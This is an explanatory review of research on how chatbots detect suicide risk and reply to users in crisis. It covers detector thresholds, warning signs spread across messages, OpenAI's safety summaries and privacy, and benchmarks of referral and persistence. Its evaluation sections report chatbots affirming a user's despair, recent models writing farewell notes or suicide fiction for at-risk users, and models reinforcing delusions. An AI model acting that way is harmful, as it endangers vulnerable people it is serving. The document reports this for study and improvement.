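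The psychologists also judged whether each chatbot's response to the risk was proportionate, which Areias and colleagues call proper escalation. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the system raised the probability of a proportionate response by 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5-chat (from 62.9% to 88.5%) and by 59.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B (from 28.3% to 87.5%). The estimated increase for GPT-5-chat is imprecise, with a plausible range of 7 to 50 points. Nearly all of the gain came from responses that would otherwise have been too weak, and overreactions did not clearly increase. However, the psychologists rated only conversations that contained a risk, so the study cannot show how the instructions affect a user who sets off a false alarm.

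Sword Health developed the system, ran the study and helped fund it. Nine of the ten authors are its employees, and the company paid the tenth for scientific advice. In the study's favour, the psychologists came from outside the company, and Sword Health published the simulated conversations.

The comparison is a bigger weakness, because the chatbots without the system received no crisis instructions. A fairer test would have put the same instructions in their system prompts from the start. That would have shown how much of the improvement came from detecting the risk and how much from telling the chatbot what to do.

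### Why most flags are false alarms

On a public set of single messages, Sword Health's classifier and its GPT-5-chat check together reached a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.98. In the earlier example of a million messages, 500 of which carry signs of risk, a detector with these rates flags 440 and misses 60. It also flags 2% of the harmless messages, or 19,990, so its precision is only about 2%.

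Suppose the developer adds a second check on the messages the detector flags. The check is right 95% of the time for both risky and harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. It keeps 418 of the 440 real cases flagged, along with about 1,000 of the 19,990 false alarms. Precision rises to about 29%, but missed cases rise from 60 to 82.

Assuming that the two models err independently is optimistic, because the same song lyric or bitter joke can mislead both. Assuming that the second model removes 95% of the classifier's false alarms may be optimistic too. On the public test set, GPT-5-chat raised specificity from 0.900 to 0.984, removing about 84% of false alarms, and the table includes a check with this lower rate. The table's last row shows the opposite arrangement, in which two equally good, independent detectors run side by side and a flag from either one is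 enough.

| Arrangement | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 440 | 60 | 19,990 | 2% |
| Detector, then a check that removes 95% of false alarms | 418 | 82 | about 1,000 | 29% |
| Detector, then a check that removes 84% of false alarms | 418 | 82 | about 3,200 | 12% |
| Either of two detectors | 493 | 7 | about 39,600 | 1% |

Precision also depends on who uses the product. At Cerebral, about 0.55% of patients' messages indicated a crisis, eleven times the share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. At that rate, the single detector in the first row would have a precision of about 20%. A detector tested in a mental-health app should therefore produce far more false alarms per real case when moved to a general assistant.

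### Matching the threshold to the action

Whether a precision of 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot shows a banner with a hotline number, users will see it after about 20,000 harmless messages in a million, which they can ignore. Some users will find the banner irritating, and those who see it often may stop reading it. But it will also appear for 440 of the 500 messages that show signs of risk.

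A call to a relative reveals a private conversation, and nobody can undo it. Even with a precision of 29%, about seven in ten calls would concern someone who had shown no real sign of risk. If the user has a violent parent or partner, the call could put them in danger. A flag from either of two detectors is therefore enough to show a banner, but a call should require agreement between several checks and, ideally, review by a person.

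To quantify this trade-off, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20. If a miss is therefore counted as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and *p* is the probability that a message is a real crisis, the expected harm is 20*p* for ignoring the message and 1 − *p* for flagging it. Flagging is better when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A team that would accept 200 unnecessary banners to avoid one miss should show the banner at about 0.5%. If a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 50%.

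This formula works only if a score of 5% means a 5% chance of a crisis. Cerebral's team chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted total of errors on its own labelled messages, which was 1% rather than the formula's 4.8%. The model's scores probably did not match real probabilities, since about a third of its training messages were crises, compared with about one in 180 in real use.

As sensitivity rises, catching each extra real case also brings more false alarms. When Farinhas and colleagues raised the larger MindGuard model's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, its false-alarm rate rose from 3.1% to 5.4%. In a test with about 42 risky messages and 1,092 harmless ones, the model would catch two more real cases but raise about 25 more false alarms.

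Sometimes the number of available staff decides the threshold. In the Ash audit, the LLM judge assessed every conversation four times. For the September 2025 sample, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's detector had not. Of these 276 conversations, 231 were harmless. For the December sample, the team required three flags out of four because the clinicians could not keep up. A company should disclose such a change, because a drop in flagged conversations may then reflect a shortage of reviewers rather than a fall in risk.

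A product can also use several thresholds at once. The mental-health company SonderMind (2026) separates messages that need no action, disclosures after which the chatbot shows resources and keeps talking, and high-risk situations that trigger a "static block". The graded approach makes sense, but the block is questionable if it ends the conversation.

### Indirect signals

Detectors are weakest when people only hint at suicide. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepSuiMind, a set of more than 1,200 messages written by GPT-4. Each message combined an association with life or death, a distorted way of thinking (such as seeing one failure as proof of being a total failure) and a source of stress, such as money trouble. In one, the speaker compares life to a film that has gone on too long and isn't sure they want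 to see the end.

Eight language models replied to these messages, and GPT-4 graded the replies. A reply passed if it met five conditions, including clearly encouraging the user to seek support from professionals or other people. For comparison, the models also replied to 309 Reddit posts whose authors wrote openly about suicide. DeepSeek-R1 passed on 52% of the indirect messages and 96% of the explicit ones. Llama 3.1 70B passed on 12% and 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 78% and 93%. GPT-3.5 passed on about 31% of both, so it often failed to recommend help even when the risk was obvious.

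Li and colleagues then added a hint to the system prompt that the user seemed to be going through something difficult. On the indirect messages, Llama's pass rate rose from 12% to 34% and Gemini's from 78% to 92%. They conclude that the models can mostly respond appropriately but fail to recognise the risk. This is plausible, but the hint may have made the models recommend help to everyone, and the test included no harmless messages to check for this. Replies that kindly acknowledged the user's despair also failed if they didn't recommend help.

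All eight models are now old, but newer systems show a similar weakness. ROOST reports that Mila's classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples but a sensitivity of only about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded examples. Areias and colleagues suggest that their system's flags may have come late partly because it missed subtle cues that the psychologists noticed.

Detectors handle explicit signs of suicide risk much better than indirect ones. A developer can partly compensate by setting a low threshold for asking directly about suicide and a higher one for every other response. If the person honestly answers "yes", the detector then has an explicit sign to work with. If the person answers "no", the chatbot should still take the earlier hint into account, because people do not always answer truthfully.

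### Languages, slang and age groups

Much of this evidence comes from English. According to the model card for *MindGuard 4B*, Sword Health trained and validated the classifier, the smaller of its two public ones, only on English conversations, and it may not cover every culture's expressions of distress. DeepSuiMind is in English too. Translating the test messages would solve only part of the problem. Low and colleagues point out that in some cultures people express distress through physical complaints or indirect emotional language, which a model trained on Western social media may misread.

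Slang and abbreviations cause errors even within one language. In three of the 80 confirmed Ash conversations that the detector missed, all about self-injury without suicidal intent, the chatbot did not give crisis contacts either. One of these cases depended on an ambiguous use of "SH", a common abbreviation for self-harm, at the end of the session. Young people's slang also changes quickly, so a detector trained on last year's messages may not recognise this year's expressions.

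Few studies report results by age. At Cerebral, the statistical model caught 98% of crises among patients aged 18 to 21 whose messages had passed the keyword list. There were only about 40 such crises, so the true figure could be as low as 87%. The result also doesn't show how well the model would work for children under 18, whose indirect signals chatbots have missed in tests. Training data can also include too few older people. Researchers build detectors from conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American support service. Low and colleagues cite figures showing that 76% of its users are under 25 and 79% are female. A detector trained on these conversations might do worse with older men.

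An overall score can hide differences between languages and age groups, so developers should measure sensitivity separately for each group. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, they need roughly 140 real cases per group. If 0.05% of messages carry signs of risk, a random sample would need about 280,000 messages to include that many. For smaller languages, it is more practical to have local clinicians and people who have been through a suicidal crisis write test messages in their own words.

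## Connecting warning signs across messages and conversations

Suppose a user is planning a household budget with a chatbot and remarks at turn 12 that their sister would have an easier life without them to look after. At turn 90 they ask for help with birthday cards for their niece, one for every year until she turns 18. At turn 160 they want to find good homes for their guitars. None of these messages mentions death, and each has an ordinary explanation. Together they suggest that the user feels like a burden and may be preparing for suicide.

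### How weak signals add up

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much three weak signals can matter. A rough starting probability is OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose users at risk are five times as likely as other users to send each of the three messages. Suppose also that the signals are independent within each group, so that sending one message doesn't change the chance of sending the others.

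The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 0.15% means odds of about 1 to 666, and each signal multiplies the first number by five. After one signal the odds are 5 to 666, a probability of 0.7%. After two they are 25 to 666, or 3.6%, and after three they are 125 to 666, or about 16%.

Staff at Cerebral would review 20 false alarms to avoid missing one crisis, which means flagging a user once the probability of a crisis reaches about 4.8%. By that standard, the user in the example should be flagged only after the third message. Even then, the probability that the user is at risk is 16%, which justifies asking a kind, direct question but not calling the sister.

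### Why real signals are not independent

The calculation overstates the risk when several signals have the same cause. A user with a terminal illness might write all three messages without any thought of suicide. Once the chatbot has seen one of them, the other two add much less evidence of risk. If a user at risk is only 1.5 times as likely as other users to write each of those two, the final probability is 1.7% instead of 16%. The same problem arises when someone describes one hopeless mood in three ways during an evening.

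Signals can also be stronger evidence together than the multiplication suggests. Giving away guitars is weak evidence by itself, but stronger after a remark about being a burden. Fixed scores for each signal cannot capture this, which is a good reason to have a language model read the messages together instead of adding up points.

A signal also becomes less informative when a detector looks for it over a longer history. Suppose a signal appears in 10% of weeks for people at risk and in 2% of weeks for everyone else, so that people at risk are five times as likely to send it in any one week. Over a year, nearly all of the people at risk will send it at least once, but so will about 65% of the other users, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. With three such signals, more than a quarter of the users who are not at risk will have sent all three by the end of the year. A detector therefore has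 to consider how close together the signals came.

### How well models connect signals within a conversation

*Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice a crisis as it emerges. The researchers built a dataset, CRADLE-Dialogue, by using GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 conversations averaging 15 turns. They varied how early the crisis became explicit. Four mental-health professionals labelled every turn, using "Alert" for the earliest ambiguous sign of a crisis and "Confirm" for the turn at which its type becomes clear. The types include suicidal ideation, self-harm and several kinds of abuse.

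At each user turn, the models received the conversation so far and their own earlier labels. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.70 for identifying which labels belonged anywhere in a conversation, but only 0.57 when it also had to place them at the right turn. Alerts were the hardest category. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave no label for 127 of the 237 Alerts. Gemini 3 Flash missed 99 and classified another 58 as confirmed crises.

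The single-turn score is harsh because a model that recognises the right crisis one turn late gets both a miss and a false alarm, although clinicians often disagree about when a risk begins. The conversations are also artificial and short, and newer models may do better. Still, these models were given every earlier message and often failed to identify what the messages meant together.

The models also confused past and present. In one conversation, a user said that an ex-partner "was abusing me" and regretted never calling the police. All six models in the example labelled the abuse as past, but the clinicians judged from the rest of the conversation that it was still going on. A model that makes this mistake about suicidal thoughts could treat a current danger as a past one.

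In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) studied how chatbots respond when a crisis emerges gradually. They first gave three small open-source mental-health chatbots 50 direct crisis prompts. The chatbots offered appropriate crisis resources in 92%, 88% and 85% of cases. The researchers then had language models play patients and talk to the chatbots over several turns. Each simulated patient's distress and trust rose or fell with the quality of the replies, and a search program explored many possible conversations, favouring those likely to go wrong.

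The search found 67 distinct ways for a conversation to fail. In 15 of them, the chatbot missed a growing crisis, and all three chatbots did so when the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly. The most common failure (19 cases) was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps affirming the user's despair. In one conversation, the user felt down at the start, said in the fifth exchange that everyone would be better off without them, and saw no point in continuing by the twelfth. The chatbot answered each message sympathetically and, in its last reply, called the user's exhaustion valid.

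The remark at the fifth exchange is a clear warning sign on its own. The chatbot's failure to ask about suicide then is at least as serious as its failure to connect the three messages.

The program searched for failures, so the count of 67 doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. On labelled samples, the model that identified the failures caught 74% of the missed crises, and 82% of the cases it flagged as missed crises were correct. The three chatbots are much smaller than current commercial assistants, so the result is better evidence about the limits of testing with direct questions than about today's products. A developer who used only that test would have concluded that the three chatbots were fairly safe.

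### OpenAI's safety summaries

When a user starts a new conversation, the earlier warning signs may not be in the transcript. OpenAI addressed this in May 2026 with safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time". They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are not meant for personalising ordinary replies.

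Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and how long ChatGPT should use it. The announcement does not give the time limit or the criteria for creating a summary. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to the added context, for example by calming the situation or refusing to give dangerous details.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. For suicide and self-harm, it reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The 39% figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Earlier messages in a single conversation are normally still in the transcript, so the 50% improvement probably came more from the new training than from the summaries.

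OpenAI didn't give the starting rate for either percentage. A 50% improvement could mean that ChatGPT's rate of safe responses in the long conversations rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

The share of safe responses in long test conversations grew by half, and it cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 67% before the update. ChatGPT therefore failed in at least a third of those tests. By the same reasoning, it failed in at least 28% of the tests across conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier failure rates were at least 50% and 39%, respectively. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday use.

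In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a minor error, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong. OpenAI does not say which is closer to the truth, or who graded the summaries.

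OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but it does not measure how an inaccurate summary affects the person it describes.

### What a chatbot does with a remembered crisis

Even an accurate memory is only useful if the chatbot responds to it at the right time. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,584 simulated users, created from chat histories donated by 22 people and varied in tone and health knowledge. In each simulation, a user talked over 60 sessions to an assistant that had a memory and was based on Google's open model Gemma 4. In two of the three kinds of run, the researchers inserted a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The user later returned to the subject in one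 kind and never mentioned it again in the other. The third kind contained no crisis. With three types of crisis and three kinds of run for each user, there were 14,256 simulations.

The researchers worked with three clinicians to judge whether advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Suggesting a long-term plan to someone still in acute distress counted as premature, and offering only breathing exercises to someone ready for therapy counted as lagging. About 21% of the assistant's advice was premature when the user never returned to the crisis, compared with 15% when the user did. Premature advice was most common with users whose recovery had stalled.

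Simulated users who claimed to be fine but still showed signs of distress received the best-timed advice of any group, with 89% of it suited to their stage of recovery. This is encouraging, but the measure covers only the timing of advice, not whether the assistant recognised that the user was still struggling.

The assistant gave advice that the clinicians considered harmful or unhelpful in about 2% of sessions. It far more often left out support they expected. After a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, 59% of sessions had such an omission if the user did not bring up the crisis again, compared with 31% if they did. The most common omission was not following up or helping the user plan what to do next. A test for harmful replies alone would miss nearly all of these omissions.

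These omissions may not all be mistakes. Someone who now wants help with a spreadsheet may not welcome a question about a past crisis. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an unprompted check-in could prevent a relapse or be an unwanted reminder. To address this, the chatbot could ask during the crisis conversation whether the user would like it to check in later. The study cannot settle the question because it covered only one assistant, used language models to label most of the replies and did not measure anyone's wellbeing.

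### Privacy and the user's control over the record

A note that a user has considered suicide is among the most sensitive records a company can hold. It could harm the user if it leaked or if a relative saw it on a shared device. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared five chatbot providers and found that users typically cannot tell who may have access to their conversations.

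Users also have less control over safety summaries than over ordinary memories. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, people can review, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation, but turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the same is true of temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. Neither help page describes a way to read or correct a safety summary.

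This exception exists because a person planning suicide might turn memory off to avoid being noticed, and a safeguard they could switch off would not protect them. But someone who chose a temporary chat for its privacy may feel deceived when they learn that ChatGPT can draw on earlier disclosures there. If such users stop confiding in the chatbot, the safeguard will have fewer signals to detect. Developers should at least explain the exception before the user starts typing.

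### False notes and recovery

An incorrect note changes how the chatbot interprets everything that follows. Suppose a system mistakes a scene from a user's novel for the user's own feelings, and the resulting note raises the estimated probability of risk to 5%. If the system then detects a signal that is five times as likely in a person at risk as in someone who isn't, the estimate rises to 21%. Without the note, the same signal would have raised it to only 0.7%. The novelist may get guarded answers to ordinary questions for weeks without knowing why.

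Evidence about ChatGPT's ordinary memory suggests how such errors could arise. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of them without being explicitly asked, and some entries turned a temporary complaint into a lasting trait. Safety summaries are a separate system with a narrower purpose, so they may not have this fault. A safety note can reduce the risk of such errors by recording what the user wrote, when and in what context, instead of a conclusion such as "suicidal".

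Recovery is harder to record than a crisis. People often get better away from the chatbot, with the help of medication, a new job or a friend, and have no reason to report it. A system that writes notes only when it detects danger will then record the crisis but not its end. Deleting notes after a fixed period limits this problem, but it also discards information that may still matter, such as a past suicide attempt, which is one of the most reliable signs of future risk. A developer could let notes about current suicidal intent expire quickly and, if the user agrees, keep a record of a past attempt for longer.

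Deleted conversations raise the same conflict. Someone may delete a chat to hide that they are planning suicide, to put a crisis behind them after recovering, or to keep the chat from a violent partner who shares their computer. A chatbot cannot tell the reason from the deletion alone, so it should not treat deletion as a warning sign. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat may leave behind a separate memory created from it, but does not explain on its help page what happens to a safety summary. A clear rule would be to delete the safety summary along with the chat unless the user chooses to keep it. Some people in danger would lose a safeguard, but the chatbot would not keep a hidden record of a crisis the user had tried to erase.

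## Replying to a person at risk

When a chatbot notices that a user may be suicidal, it should use its next few replies to acknowledge what the user said, ask directly about their safety, and withhold dangerous details while helping with everything else. It should also refer the user to people outside the chat, ask what stands in the way of getting that help, keep talking, and come back to the subject later. The reasons for these steps come mostly from gatekeeper training and research on clinicians and patients, so they are less certain to apply to a chatbot.

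### The order of a good reply

Suppose a user is writing to their landlord with a chatbot's help and adds, "Not sure why I'm bothering. I've been thinking about killing myself." The chatbot could begin, "I'm glad you told me. Thinking about killing yourself while you're also scared of losing your home sounds exhausting." This reply names the suicidal thoughts instead of offering only general sympathy. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, warn that a reply that doesn't acknowledge the risk can seem to play down the danger and may deter the user from seeking help. The open model they tested, OLMo-2-32b, almost always expressed empathy. But when a user's first message mentioned past suicidal thoughts, the model acknowledged the risk only an estimated 27% of the time.

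The same reply should also ask, "Are you thinking of doing it tonight?" The answer helps show whether the user has some intention to act, and so how urgent the next steps are. Asking does not plant the idea of suicide, and research cited by Judd and colleagues suggests it may reduce suicidal thoughts. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided it. Those trials tested treatments rather than one question from a chatbot, so they support this step only indirectly.

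The user answers, "Not tonight," but then asks for information that would make an attempt more dangerous. The chatbot replies, "I won't help with that, because I don't want you to get hurt. I do want to finish this letter with you, and to hear what happened today." Because it can't be there in person, the chatbot then suggests someone outside the chat, asking, "Would you call or text 988 now, or is there anyone who could come over this evening?" (988 is the American crisis line.)

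The user writes, "No, I'm not calling anyone." When the chatbot asks what puts them off, they say they would have to explain everything to a stranger. The chatbot asks who already knows some of it. The user mentions a cousin, and the chatbot offers to help write her a text.

Designers should expect users to decline the first suggestion to seek help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that when people search for suicide online and see a crisis line's details, only a minority call. Many patients also miss follow-up appointments after emergency care for a suicidal crisis, and those with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to get help. Once a user has said why they won't call, the chatbot can suggest something they might be willing to do.

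While the user waits for the cousin to answer, the chatbot goes back to the letter. This keeps the user company at a time when suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. Twenty turns later it asks, "Did your cousin write back? And are you still having thoughts of killing yourself?" It has to ask again because the user's earlier answer may no longer be true, and changing the subject doesn't necessarily mean the user has recovered.

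If the user had said "yes, tonight", the chatbot should instead start its next reply by urging the user to contact an emergency service and asking who is nearby.

### Safe completion and its limits

The reply about the letter is an example of safe completion, in which a chatbot gives as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. As with the novelist's scene about a suicide, the chatbot leaves out the dangerous part, briefly says so and completes the rest.

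Refusing every question that mentions suicide works less well, because many of these questions are harmless and some dangerous questions don't mention it. In August, Euronews (2025) reported on a study in which ChatGPT often gave no direct answer to low-risk questions, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good online resources, but directly answered some far riskier ones.

However, safe completion does not cover some tasks that are dangerous for a suicidal user even though the finished text would contain no dangerous information. One example is writing a farewell note to a sister.

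Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found that recent models still sometimes help with such tasks. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (August 2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The users were written as people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. LLM judges graded the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

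The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user. In a few cases they helped users prepare for death, for example by writing farewell notes.

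Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* describes this result more strongly, reporting that most models were too willing to help with fiction, farewell notes and similar tasks. Transluce's summary suggests that help with fiction is common and help with farewell notes is rare. Axios also reports that models increasingly mix helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and still write the text they asked for. Older models more often gave the harmful help without expressing concern, but adding kind words and a hotline number does little good if the reply still includes a farewell note.

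Besides checking a request for dangerous details, the chatbot should consider whether fulfilling it would bring this user closer to a suicide attempt, given everything they have said. If a user wants help writing a goodbye letter, for example, the chatbot should ask why before declining, because someone with a terminal illness may have a good reason to write a letter for their children to read later. If the letter would bring the user closer to an attempt, the chatbot can decline to write it and offer to help the user tell the same people how bad things have become.

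Transluce worked closely with the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it privileged access to their systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce published the transcripts, its grading rubrics and a template of its agreements with the companies so that outsiders can check its work.

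### How often chatbots refer users to help

Nepal and colleagues tested referrals in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 for each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Every conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians adapted from the Columbia scale. Five of the statements expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide, and five expressed intent.

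All 2,550 conversations included a referral, which the study defined as any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat or to be near another person. In 99.7% of conversations, the referral came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of the first replies also asked about the user's safety.

In October 2026, however, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), in TIME, reported new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research was very probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI. It covers 25 models and 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. For each conversation, a clinician settled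 on a list of criteria for a good reply, about ten on average. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one for directing the user to help.

But a model can miss one of these criteria and still refer the user to someone. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion. In 94.5% of them, the model offered some route to human help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. In the other 5.5%, it offered no route. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, models failed to refer the user to anyone in about one in 50 conversations where they had recognised the crisis. That figure is much closer to Nepal and colleagues' results than the TIME headline suggests.

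Nepal and colleagues counted a referral wherever it appeared in a conversation, while *DistressBench* gives credit only for the last reply. In 21% of the examined conversations with more than one user message, an earlier reply had offered a way to get help but the last one had not.

The simulated users also differed. All of those in Nepal and colleagues' test said outright that they wished to be dead or were thinking of suicide, while some in *DistressBench* only hinted at distress. Models met all the recognition criteria in only about two-thirds of the *DistressBench* conversations, and the 35.3% figure is based on those conversations alone.

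Current chatbots nearly always suggest help when a user talks openly about suicide, but they often leave out a specific step that a clinician would want. An older study found more outright failures. General-purpose chatbots did not refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* (October 2025).

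In *DistressBench*, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 85.2% of those for compassion, but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, which means helping the user to become calmer and safer. Models did not do noticeably better when the user was already acting on a plan than when the user was still making one.

High scores on *DistressBench* do not always mean better replies, because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. The top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell to seventh place when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. Someone in a crisis may not read a reply that long. A chatbot that spreads the same steps over several short messages, as in the example with the landlord, would get credit only for the steps in the last message.

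### What chatbots do after the user says no

Nepal and colleagues mainly studied what happens after the first referral. Their simulated user turned it down with the first of ten scripted refusals, saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user sent the second refusal, and so on. The researchers counted how many refusals it took before each chatbot stopped recommending help.

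Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average, at 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped making referrals after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still made a referral after the tenth refusal.

Five of the chatbots were newer versions of others in the test, and all five persisted less than their predecessors. Average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The declines were small for Gemini Flash, which started near the maximum, and for both Claude pairs, which started close to zero.

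After the refusals, the simulated user switched to medieval history for ten messages. The chatbots recommended outside help again in 53.6% of conversations. The table shows how differently five of them behaved. The three middle columns are percentages of replies after a refusal, and the last is a percentage of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
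|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

The number of refusals before a chatbot stops recommending help can make it look more negligent than it is. The script changed the subject to medieval history after the first reply without a referral, so the test could not show whether the chatbot would have suggested help again two messages later. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest count, but it asked about safety in every reply after a refusal and recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early, but it almost never recommended help again.

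Chatbots were only slightly more persistent with users who disclosed intent than with those who expressed a passive wish to be dead, averaging 4.27 refusals compared with 3.01. The difference was larger after the change of subject, when chatbots recommended help again in 68.4% of conversations about intent and 40.0% of those about a passive wish. Even so, persistence depended far more on the chatbot than on how much danger the user described.

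The chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The most persistent chatbots weigh heavily in that figure because they wrote a large share of the replies, but even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so only about 12% of the time. Some of the scripted refusals gave the chatbots an obvious opening to ask. In one, the user said that talking to someone else would not fix the problem, and in another, that nobody understood them or ever would.

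The test had other limits. The user had no age or history and gave the same refusals in the same order, whatever the chatbot wrote. A language model coded the content of the replies, and the researchers checked its coding against one person's coding of 100 replies. They also reached the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the system prompts and safety layers of consumer apps. Transluce found that consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models on developer interfaces, except that they showed banners with crisis resources. Such a banner could keep a hotline number on the screen after the chatbot had stopped mentioning it.

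### The case against withdrawing

A chatbot can also respond to risk by ending the conversation or no longer inviting the user to continue. Judd and colleagues studied this in July 2025 with 43 volunteers in the United States, 40 of them practising therapists and three trainees. Each volunteer played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury. The volunteers rated OLMo-2-32b's 829 replies as they received them.

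Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. If a client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance if they disclosed it in the first. But over the same messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

Judd and colleagues give several reasons why this could be harmful. Many people confide in a chatbot because they fear judgement from those around them, so if it suddenly seems to lose interest, they may feel the rejection they were trying to avoid. Earlier research links such stigma to distrust and less willingness to continue treatment. Loneliness can contribute to suicidal thoughts, and a longer conversation may help a person get past a sudden impulse.

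Their experiment cannot show why the invitations declined. Each message added both a turn and a risk factor, and the experiment had no comparison group of clients without risk factors, so the model might invite less discussion as any conversation grows longer. The study also tested only one open model and provides no evidence about real users.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. Sentio's *Original Research: Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models from 2025 and found that only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited further dialogue. Sentio's staff also worked on the study by Judd and colleagues. Sentio suggests that continuing the conversation might help the user feel supported until they can reach a person. But it adds that, for a system that can do little to keep anyone safe, it might be more responsible to stop and firmly direct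 the user to a trusted person or crisis service.

Ending the chat helps only if the user then contacts someone, and many do not. A user who ignores the hotline number and loses the chat has nobody to talk to. The strongest objection to continuing is that an always-available chatbot may make calling the hotline seem unnecessary. This is a reason to keep recommending help during the conversation, but a weak reason to end it.

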